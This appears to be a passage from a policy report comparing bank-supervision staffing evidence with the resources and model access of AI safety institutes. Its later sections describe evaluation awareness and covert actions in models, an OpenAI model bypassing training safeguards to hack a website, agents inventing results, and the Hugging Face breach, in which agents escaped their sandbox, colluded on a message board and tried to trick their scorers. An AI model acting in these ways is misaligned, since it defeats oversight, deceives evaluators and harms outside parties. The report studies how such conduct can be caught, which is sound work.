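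The estimated cost is less certain. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of about $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. They estimated the number of failures by working out how much each type of risk raised the odds of failure at thrifts elsewhere and applying the result to the district, a calculation they call naive. They have firmer evidence that troubled thrifts stayed open longer, which can increase an insolvent lender's losses. Among thrifts that eventually failed, those in the district were about three times as likely to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before failing.

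All of this evidence comes from one episode in one region, just after Congress had allowed thrifts to make new kinds of risky investments. Supervision there nearly disappeared, so the study is better evidence of the value of having supervisors than of the value of adding a few to a well-staffed team.

The effect of the number of supervisors also can't be separated from the effect of their skill, because experienced people left and new recruits replaced them. In 1984 the share of trainees among the district's examiners was about twice the national figure. Before the move, the president of the Little Rock bank had warned that supervisory skills were "not routinely available in any job market".

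### When similar banks get unequal attention

Most decisions about staffing are less drastic. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the Federal Reserve's district map to study smaller differences in supervision. The twelve districts still have the boundaries that officials drew more than a century ago, although banking has since moved and grown. In 2014 the largest banking company in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A mid-sized bank can therefore be among the largest in one district but not in another.

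Each district's managers focus most on their own largest banks. Records of supervisors' working time from 2006 to 2014 show that roughly the five largest banks in each district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict. Hirtle and colleagues paired these banks, which ranked about fourth in their district on average, with similar banks in other districts that ranked about eleventh, and compared the two groups' results from 1991 to 2014.

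The banks that got more attention had roughly 15 to 25 percent fewer loans in or near default than their peers, and their earnings varied about 40 percent less from quarter to quarter. The differences were largest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. Yet these banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The two groups had similar capital ratios, so the greater safety did not come from holding more capital.

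The main weakness is the assumption that a bank's rank in its region affects it only through its supervisors. The leading bank may also have more loyal customers or weaker competitors, and Hirtle and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule this out. They also couldn't test whether supervisory attention prevents failures, because too few banks in the sample failed. The comparison excludes the very largest banks because no lower-ranked banks were similar enough to compare them with, and the largest bank that remained had just under $100 billion in assets.

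Eisenbach and colleagues also used the Federal Reserve's time records, and combined district rank with two other reasons why a bank might get more or less attention than its condition warrants. First, a bank receives fewer hours when other banks in its district need more. Second, small, simple banks with good ratings need an examination only every second year, so the hours spent on them rise and fall on a schedule.

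They estimate that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress (failure or one of the two worst ratings) in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3 percent. For banks already in poor condition, the reduction is about eight points. The effect almost vanished when they compared hours with outcomes without accounting for why the hours differed, as one would expect if supervisors concentrate on troubled banks.

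Supervisors assign the ratings themselves, so this measure of stress partly reflects their opinions. Eisenbach and colleagues also tested for unusually low profits, which do not depend on the ratings, and again found that more supervisory hours helped.

Their estimate for outright failure is harder to accept at face value. Doubling the hours supposedly cuts the yearly chance of failure by about one percentage point, which is more than the average chance of half a point. The same estimate underlies a rough calculation that spending 1 percent more on supervision would cost the three federal agencies $47 million and avert about $270 million in expected losses. That calculation applies an average effect to all $19 trillion of assets under Federal Reserve supervision, but giant banks hold much of those assets, and only one of the top-ranked banks in the sample failed. The calculation gives some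 reason to think that extra supervisors pay for themselves, but the size of the return is very uncertain.

The study is more useful for deciding how to divide a limited staff. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved supervisors towards large banks. After adjusting for bank size and risk, supervisory hours rose by about 90 percent at banks with more than $10 billion in assets and fell by about 20 percent at smaller ones. The model implies that risk fell at the large banks but rose by more at the small ones. The shift may still have been right, because the failure of a large bank does far more harm.

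Supervising a large bank also takes less effort per dollar of assets. According to the model, a bank that is 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more supervision, so one that triples in size needs roughly twice as much. Tarullo notes that the largest banks' assets tripled while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff grew by half. By the model's estimate, the staffing shortfall is smaller than that comparison suggests, but it remains.

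Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that bank distress during the financial crisis and its immediate aftermath would have been about 10 percent lower if the Federal Reserve had entered 2007 with its 2014 staffing. That is a worthwhile improvement, but most of the distress would still have occurred.

Five of the six economists behind these two studies worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has an interest in finding that Federal Reserve supervision works. The time records are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the results. These concerns apply less to the Little Rock study. Its authors also worked at the Federal Reserve, but they studied a different agency and used the thrifts' own financial reports.

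### Distance and strictness

An agency can also weaken supervision without cutting staff, by moving supervisors further from the banks or telling them to be more lenient. Hirtle and colleagues report that a study of supervisory office closures by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, along with a similar study, suggests that banks take more risk and become less profitable after nearby supervisors leave. A closure may reduce the attention banks receive, but supervisors may also lose local knowledge and informal contact. The finding therefore supports the case for more attention only if closures affect banks mainly by reducing attention.

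According to Eisenbach and colleagues, Granja and Leuz found that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overlooked the danger at AIG, supervised differently from the agencies that took over its work after Congress abolished it. A change of agency can make supervision stricter even if the number of supervisors stays the same, so this evidence is more relevant to supervisors' willingness to act than to staffing.

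Some research seems to contradict the idea that the number of supervisors matters. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared state and federal supervisors who rated the same kinds of banks. They found lasting differences in how the two groups assigned ratings but, as Kandrac and Schlusche note, no link between the number of examiners and how lenient a regulator was. More staff could still make banks safer, because even if a large staff gives generous ratings, a bank may behave more cautiously when somebody is likely to look at its loans. Ordinary differences in staffing may also be too small to matter much, whereas the Little Rock district lost nearly all its supervisors.

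The studies also differ on whether supervision slows banks' growth. Hirtle and colleagues found that closer attention did not slow growth, but they note that most earlier research linked tougher supervisory standards to slower lending. The thrifts in the Little Rock district grew much faster once their supervisors had gone. One possible reason for the difference is that closer monitoring does little to restrict a bank's lending if the standards stay the same, while tighter standards force it to turn borrowers away. Any competent supervisor would have wanted to stop much of the growth in the Little Rock district.

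### The staff cuts since 2025

The United States is now moving to cut supervisory staff, the opposite of what these studies support. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve planned a 30 percent cut, which would leave about 2,600 supervisory staff if applied to the 2022 total, not far above the 2001 level. Tarullo also cites a July 2025 report of job cuts at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, while a bill on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value) was adding to its work.

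If supervisory hours fell as much as staff numbers, the estimates by Eisenbach and colleagues would imply that an average bank's yearly chance of severe stress rises by very roughly one percentage point, a large increase from about 5 percent. The real effect could easily differ. Managers can protect the most important work, and if Tarullo is right that examiners spend too much time on minor defects, they could safely drop some of that work. The harm depends on whether agencies cut that work or the work that finds hidden dangers.

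A period without bank failures soon after the cuts would be weak evidence that the cuts were safe, because failures can take years to appear. In the Little Rock district, risky lending was still rising two years after the supervisors left, and many of the losses came later in the decade.

Even in hindsight, researchers will find it hard to isolate the effect of the staff cuts, because the agencies' new leaders have also relaxed how supervisors treat banks. If banks take more risk, the cause could be fewer supervisors, more lenient ones, or both.

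### Hours of attention and quality of attention

A time record counts an hour by a novice the same as an hour by an expert. It would also have counted the SEC's fruitless examinations of Madoff as attention. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they don't observe the quality of supervision. They expect districts to send their best people to their largest banks, in which case some of the benefit they attribute to extra hours may come from better supervisors.

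These studies provide much more evidence about a shortage of staff than about a shortage of expertise, because the dangers they cover were mostly familiar. Even before 1980, the thrift regulators' own capital rules treated construction and commercial property loans as riskier than home loans, and thrifts disclosed these loans in their regular reports. A competent supervisor with enough time could see the problem, but the Little Rock district had too few staff to look for it.

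AI safety institutes are short of people too, and the thrift episode suggests that the first few competent overseers may matter more than later additions. But the thrift supervisors could press directors to change course, backed by the threat of federal orders. An institute with the same number of staff but only the power to advise may not get the same response from developers.

The bank studies also followed ordinary lenders over many years, and none measured a gap in technical understanding. An institute choosing between ten more generalists and three leading specialists would need a comparison of teams that work the same hours but differ in expertise, which these studies do not provide.

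## How large the gap is at AI institutes and regulators

The US government allocates $10 million a year to CAISSI, the federal center that tests frontier AI models. That is about one-eighth of what the UK's AI Security Institute receives, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, so the British budget is roughly $80 million. The three US federal banking agencies spend far more on supervision, about $4.7 billion a year, judging by Eisenbach and colleagues' estimate that 1 percent more supervision would cost $47 million.

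But those agencies cover thousands of banks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) counts only about five frontier developers. A small body could watch each of them closely, so staff per firm is a fairer measure of the gap than total budget.

### People per firm

Budgets give a rough idea of how many people each body could afford. If an employee costs $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits and office costs, the US center could employ at most 40 people and the UK institute at most 320. The $250,000 is an assumption, not a figure from either government. The table divides these staff among five developers and compares the result with the bank examiner figures from earlier sections.

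| Overseer | People per large firm | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2014 | About 21 | Average team plus risk specialists |
| OCC at JPMorgan, 2012 | About 65 | Examiners on site |
| US center (CAISSI), 2026 | At most 8 | $10 million, five developers |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | At most 64 | Roughly $80 million, five developers |

The figures for the two AI bodies are upper limits. Each body would reach its limit only if it spent all its money on staff who work on those five companies, and none on computing, research grants or other developers' models. If specialists cost twice as much, the limits fall to 4 and 32.

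Even at its maximum size, the US center would have only as many people per developer as the smallest team at the New York Fed, not counting the Fed's risk specialists. The UK institute compares much better, although the OCC's 65 examiners missed the danger in JPMorgan's derivatives. A large American bank also usually answers to more than one agency, so its total number of examiners is higher than either banking figure in the table.

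The EU AI Office is harder to place on this scale, because it is part of the European Commission and does much besides overseeing frontier developers. Because it can legally demand a developer's test results, it doesn't have to run every test itself, but it needs staff who can tell whether the results are sound. The Office of Thrift Supervision had the authority to examine AIG but lacked staff who could make this kind of judgment.

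In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect that the scarcest resource for any new overseer will be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, because these people increasingly work in the private sector. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the institute that houses the US center, so both know the problem from experience.

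### Computing

Computing is probably a smaller obstacle than staff. Training a model takes enormous computing power, but testers only have to run the finished model, which Khan notes is comparatively cheap. The cost rises when they let an AI agent work for hours and repeat the same task many times. Khan thinks testers are limited more by the pay of scarce experts and the cost of classified computing systems, which they need if they use secret information about weapons or hacking.

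Britain has some public computing power. When the government founded the institute in 2023, it had already chosen a supercomputer called Isambard-AI as a national resource for AI research. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* predicted that the machine would be among the most powerful in Europe built specifically for AI.

The British budget of October 2026 gives some sense of the developers' relative wealth. OpenAI and Anthropic promised a government programme against biological threats up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models. In the same package, the government added £120 million to the budget of the AI Security Institute, its main AI testing body, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value.

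### Budgets and workloads since 2023

The UK institute has gained money and duties. Its first task in 2023 was to set up a process for testing powerful models before their launch (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

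The £120 million announced in 2026 (about $161 million, by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) is twice the institute's current annual budget. It would triple the budget for one year if the institute may spend it all in that year, or raise the annual budget by about two-thirds if it is spread over three years. The Associated Press was still using the one-eighth comparison at the end of November, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, so that figure may not include the increase.

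Within weeks of the new funding, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the institute more work. He wants it to publish details of international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. He has also offered its expertise to other countries, and independent evaluations to AI companies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This work will probably need the same specialists who test models before release.

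Compulsory testing would add further to the AI Security Institute's work. In October 2025 a peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, and the government replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since said that the government would consider forcing companies to submit to tests before deployment if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

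The American center has also gained duties, but it has been losing leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who heads the center's parent institute, has since run the center as well. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The three may go on working on the same subject, but their departure would matter to a center with perhaps 40 employees or fewer.

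Congress may eventually reverse the decline. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would give the center a permanent basis in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Khan estimates that a broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan implies about $100 million a year, which would be ten times the current budget and more than the UK institute had before its increase. Even if either bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

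### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump had promised an AI force modelled on the Space Force, a branch of the US military with its own personnel and budget. On 4 October 2026 he instead announced a White House task force led by officials who already have other jobs. They include Jay Clayton, the intelligence director; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the director of the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

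The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the federal government should play, so its deadline is around the start of February 2027. Its charter also requires it to review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and hacks, and to recommend better responses under existing legal powers. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it won't carry out its own AI research.

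None of these accounts mentions a staff or budget for the Force. In November the Justice Department set up a separate task force to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI. The task force therefore adds people to fight misuse but doesn't obviously help with testing developers' models.

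Clayton, a lawyer who previously chaired the SEC, has no background in the technology industry, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes. But the intelligence agencies he oversees have resources the center needs. Khan observes that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing that no company can match, but lacks the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements to use them in testing AI models. A task force under the intelligence director could in principle fix that without hiring many people. Its report should make it clearer whether it intends to.

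### What happens when the tester runs out of time

A shortage of staff matters more if the law gives testers a deadline. OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI legislation, published on 2 June 2026 and examined clause by clause in Khan's commentary, included one. Under the proposal, the most capable models would need an evaluation by the center before public release. The center could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

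The law would also set a deadline for the center. If the center missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement binds developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI is the center's former name).

Suppose an evaluation takes ten people 30 days, the law allows 30 days for it, and the center has 20 testers. The center can then evaluate two models at a time, or about 24 a year. That may be enough for five developers over a whole year, but if three of them submit models in the same month, the center must either leave one untested or spread its staff across all three and test them badly. Idle weeks earlier in the year would not help. A developer that expected an unwelcome finding could choose a busy month to submit its model.

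An unfinished evaluation also undermines the rest of the scheme. The center can't block a release, so the main pressure on a developer before release is having to publish the center's findings, and a center that runs out of time may have none. Developers would still be liable for severe harm afterwards, but as Khan notes, liability can't undo a catastrophe, and the blueprint says little about what the legal standard would be.

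OpenAI's proposal partly anticipates this objection. The requirement would begin only once the center had enough expertise and capacity, and the blueprint asks Congress to fund the center properly and add duties gradually. But these provisions don't address a center that weakens after the requirement begins. The American center lost two directors in four months of 2026, and a new administration or a tighter budget could shrink a well-staffed center just as quickly.

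There are also good reasons for a deadline. Without one, an understaffed agency could hold up a useful product indefinitely, and its managers would have little reason to hurry. Khan also accepts that it is legitimate to try to keep a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. Her alternatives are to tie the center's funding to the number of evaluations it must carry out, or to replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension seems easier to write into law, since it doesn't depend on Congress voting for enough money every year, but it would make developers wait because of a delay they did not cause.

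Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. That would give the government's testers far more authority, but they would still need enough staff to find the dangers, and lawmakers would still have to decide what happens when testing runs late.

All of this concerns proposals, because testing in the United States is still voluntary, but the question is likely to come up again. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would review models for up to 30 days before release. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the plan and point out that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. Nobody therefore knows how much a team of a given size can evaluate in 30 days.

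Published reports also do not show how many models the American center tests now. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing its findings. The center's staff can do more by using tests that other organisations build, though they still have to decide what a bad score means. One example is the set of chemistry questions that Scale AI published in October, which FedScoop reports are meant to help government agencies judge how risky a model is in that field.

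### Dangers outside the test

A thorough evaluation that finishes on time can still miss important dangers. OpenAI's blueprint lists four main risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure the last two. Under the blueprint, the center would develop one with the companies it is measuring, partly from data they supply. A small staff would find it hard to challenge the companies' choices, even if the center formally wrote the standard.

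Existing tests also become less useful over time. Nguyen and colleagues note that benchmarks saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Developers change their systems after release, so a test result may not describe the product people use a few months later. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a developer's processes and monitor its systems continuously than approve each model once. This approach is closer to bank supervision and would probably require more staff.

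Testing before release also comes too late to catch dangers that arise during development. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The OpenAI blueprint acknowledges that governments need more information than tests before release provide, and proposes periodic assessments of how developers use their most capable models internally. The center would have to certify the outside assessors who carried them out, adding to the work of the same small group of experts.

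### What a small body can do well

The UK AI Security Institute's research is the best evidence that an overseer can be competent without matching a developer's size. The institute compared the hacking abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It reports on its undated website that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

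Governments can use the lag between companies' models and free alternatives to estimate how long they have before a hacking ability that one company keeps behind its safeguards becomes available to everyone. Developers mainly test their own products and have little commercial reason to publish how fast free alternatives are catching up. A public body can test rival companies' models in the same way and track the lag over time.

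The institute has also run large experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive and published the study in *Science*. Because *Science* is peer-reviewed, the study is stronger evidence of the institute's competence than the institute's description of itself. Narayan, the responsible minister, calls it "really, really unique" for a government to see frontier models before their release, and says that only the United States is in the same position. As minister, he has an interest in praising the arrangement.

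These successes came in subjects that the institute chose and could study at its own pace. A team preparing for a release has to examine whatever the developer has built, by a date that the developer largely sets. Tarullo's account of bank supervision suggests that the danger is often something nobody had thought to look for. Good research on hacking and persuasion is only limited evidence that the institute would notice such a danger.

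Developers may also lack some of what the institute lacks. In November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. In the same letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it was highly uncertain about this. The thrift regulators who misjudged AIG could have hired people who already understood credit default swaps, but even the best specialists an AI institute can hire may not know how to show that a much more capable system is safe.

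## Access to models and to internal information

A bank examiner can ask for any report or data the bank produces, question its staff and test individual transactions. Testers at an AI safety institute may be just as skilled, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. Testing a model can settle some claims about its safety, but checking others requires inspecting the company's records and questioning its staff, which outsiders have rarely had a right to do.

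*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what testers may do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how much time they get. More of one doesn't make up for too little of another. For example, a tester with deep access for three days may learn less than one with shallow access for a month.

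### What testers can learn from the model

Most testers begin by sending the model prompts through an online interface and reading its answers. Researchers call this black-box access because the tester can't see what happens between the prompt and the answer. If the model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, the tester has shown that it can. Failing to get them is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may lack the knowledge, it may have refused, a separate filter may have blocked the answer, or the tester may have worded the prompt badly.

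Developers often cap the number of prompts testers can run, which makes rare behaviour easy to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 200 attempts. A tester limited to 100 attempts has a 61 percent chance of never seeing it (0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times). With 1,000 attempts, the chance falls below 1 percent. If the product had millions of users, some of them would encounter the behaviour every day.

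Removing the safeguards makes a failed test easier to interpret. A "helpful-only" version of a model has not had the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Developers can also switch off the classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off. Such a test shows what people could do with a model if they got past the filters or stole it. Testers also need the protected version to find out how easily people could get past the filters.

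Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers who can read these reasoning traces can sometimes distinguish a model that could not do a task from one that chose not to. But a trace may omit something that influenced the answer, so a harmless-looking trace can't prove that the model isn't deceptive.

Testers with what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access get a limited view inside the model. They may see the probability it assigned to each possible next word, which in some cases lets them measure the probability of a one-in-200 answer without waiting for it to appear. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous ability, the model probably had it already. Fine-tuning therefore gives a better upper limit on what a model can do, which is especially useful if customers will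 be able to retrain it. It reveals less about what the unaltered model tends to do.

White-box access covers the model's internals, including its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Testers can train a detector, called a probe, to recognise the activations that accompany lying, for example, and then use it to check for the same pattern elsewhere. They can also suppress a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods revealed dangerous abilities that prompting had missed. However, a probe may find nothing because it is a poor detector.

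### Models that recognise a test

The best argument for access to a model's internals is evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) collects the evidence. Apollo tests models for developers and would benefit from the access it recommends, but much of the paper's evidence comes from experiments that developers ran or took part in.

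In one experiment, researchers working with OpenAI edited the reasoning traces of the model o3. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when they removed passages suggesting it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. A tester who could only send prompts could not have run this experiment.

Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of its awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model, the written reasoning showed this awareness 0.8 percent of the time. Probes of the model's activations found unstated awareness 6.5 percent of the time. A newer Anthropic method, which translates activations into text, found signs of unstated awareness 16 percent of the time.

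Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume every black-box result is materially distorted, which seems too strong for some results. If a model breaks into a test computer, it has the skill to do so whether or not it recognised the test. Distortion is a much bigger problem for reassuring results and for claims about what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its operators.

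Access to a model's internals reduces the problem of test awareness but does not remove it. When Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns linked to test awareness in two models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased, but it is hard to know how much awareness remained. Apollo's most practical proposal is that outside evaluators should get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. That standard would cover new techniques without needing a rewrite.

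### What only the company's records and staff can show

Even with perfect tests, an auditor learns nothing about a model that the developer has not offered for testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers keep many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly conclude that the main product is well controlled and miss a more dangerous system that only employees use.

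Different records help to check different claims:

- Full reports of internal tests show whether the company published only the favourable results.
- Logs show what models did when employees used or tested them, including incidents that an outside test might never reproduce.
- Training records can show whether the company accidentally rewarded a model for cheating.
- Minutes and release checklists show whether managers followed their own safety rules.
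- Interviews show whether employees follow the written procedure in practice, and whether anyone objected to a decision.

All of this can mislead if the company withholds records or employees are afraid to talk. One partial check is to compare a developer's total computing power with the uses it has declared, since a large gap could mean a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult.

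They combine access to the model and access to the company into four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of prompts, with and without safeguards; reasoning traces; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
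| 2 | Months of work; some view inside the model; internal records; staff interviews | Deliberate concealment; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full internals of all models; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks designed to catch active deception | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

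Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible.

Supervisors of the largest US banks already have something close to the third level, with year-round access to a bank's documents, meetings and staff. The law gives them this access, whereas an auditor invited by the company may worry about being invited back. But the case of Silicon Valley Bank showed that even this access doesn't guarantee that supervisors will understand the records.

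### What evaluators had in 2025 and 2026

Most outside evaluators worked near the bottom of this scale. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run the tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

Conditions had not obviously improved by July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers had days to do testing that they used to have weeks for. Testing groups often shared a single interface and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, attributed these problems to the arrangement being voluntary. Companies can withdraw access, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side." By contrast, a bank can't deny an examiner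 access because of a harsh report.

Developers have sometimes been much more open. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and extensive unpublished information for a report that METR published in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment or inventing results. Evaluators would have struggled to find many of these by prompting a released product. But the companies volunteered, and METR could not have compelled them to take part.

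Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from AI developers. It sends the developer a formal request with a stated purpose and a deadline, and it can fine a developer that refuses or gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and can demand technical access, including to source code.

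Officials who can request documents under the EU AI Act must still know which ones to ask for, and a formal request is slower than asking someone at a regular meeting, as bank examiners can. The Act also focuses on models that companies offer on the European market, so it may not cover models that developers use only internally.

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which it does not define, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think that letting evaluators prompt the model and giving them minimal information could meet the "best practice" mentioned in the Code, while "state of the art" would require some access to the model's internals. The Commission could define appropriate access in guidance, as Apollo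 has urged.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the system that scored them.

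OpenAI had seen several warning signs. The chronology below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report, with details from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another | Nobody, as far as the report shows |
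| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A security alert led to agents in a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system | OpenAI's incident responders, though their leaders did not grasp the message board's significance |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | OpenAI |
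| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know who the attacker was |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not the culprit |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, told Hugging Face and made an announcement | Everyone |
| 29 July | Outside investigators began work at OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit |
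| Late August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI | No change yet; other states had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

Governments knew about the Hugging Face breach by 21 July at the latest, when OpenAI made its announcement. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, complained that reporting such incidents was still voluntary. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging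 Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not apply to the model that carried out most of the breach.

Testing OpenAI's public products would almost certainly not have revealed the danger, because an unreleased research model powered about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI also later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this kind of test, so someone testing the public product could have been falsely reassured.

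Testing the research model without safeguards would have been more useful. An evaluator might have learned that it was good at hacking and kept looking for workarounds when a task was impossible. But a test run outside OpenAI's systems would not have shown that agents were already reaching the internet from inside them. Access to the model's internals would probably have added little, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning traces.

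Logs and incident records offered the best chance of an earlier warning. Someone could have found the agents' notes in the training logs in mid-May, but only if they had thought to look. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. By 5 July, incident responders knew that agents had taken over an internal system. An examiner who saw their findings would have had good reason to ask why the tests were restarting two days later.

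Interviews might also have helped, because people within OpenAI knew different things about the problem. One team had seen unauthorised internet access in May, but in July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. Asking several people the same question, as the New York Fed does, could have exposed this kind of mismatch.

But OpenAI had all of this access and still didn't stop the tests in time. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An outside overseer would have seen the same alerts among many others and would have had to recognise their importance, as JPMorgan's examiners failed to do with reports of broken risk limits. The overseer would also have needed the power to stop the tests or enough influence to persuade OpenAI to do so. Access to incident records would have given a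 competent overseer a realistic chance of raising the alarm, but it might not have prevented the attack.

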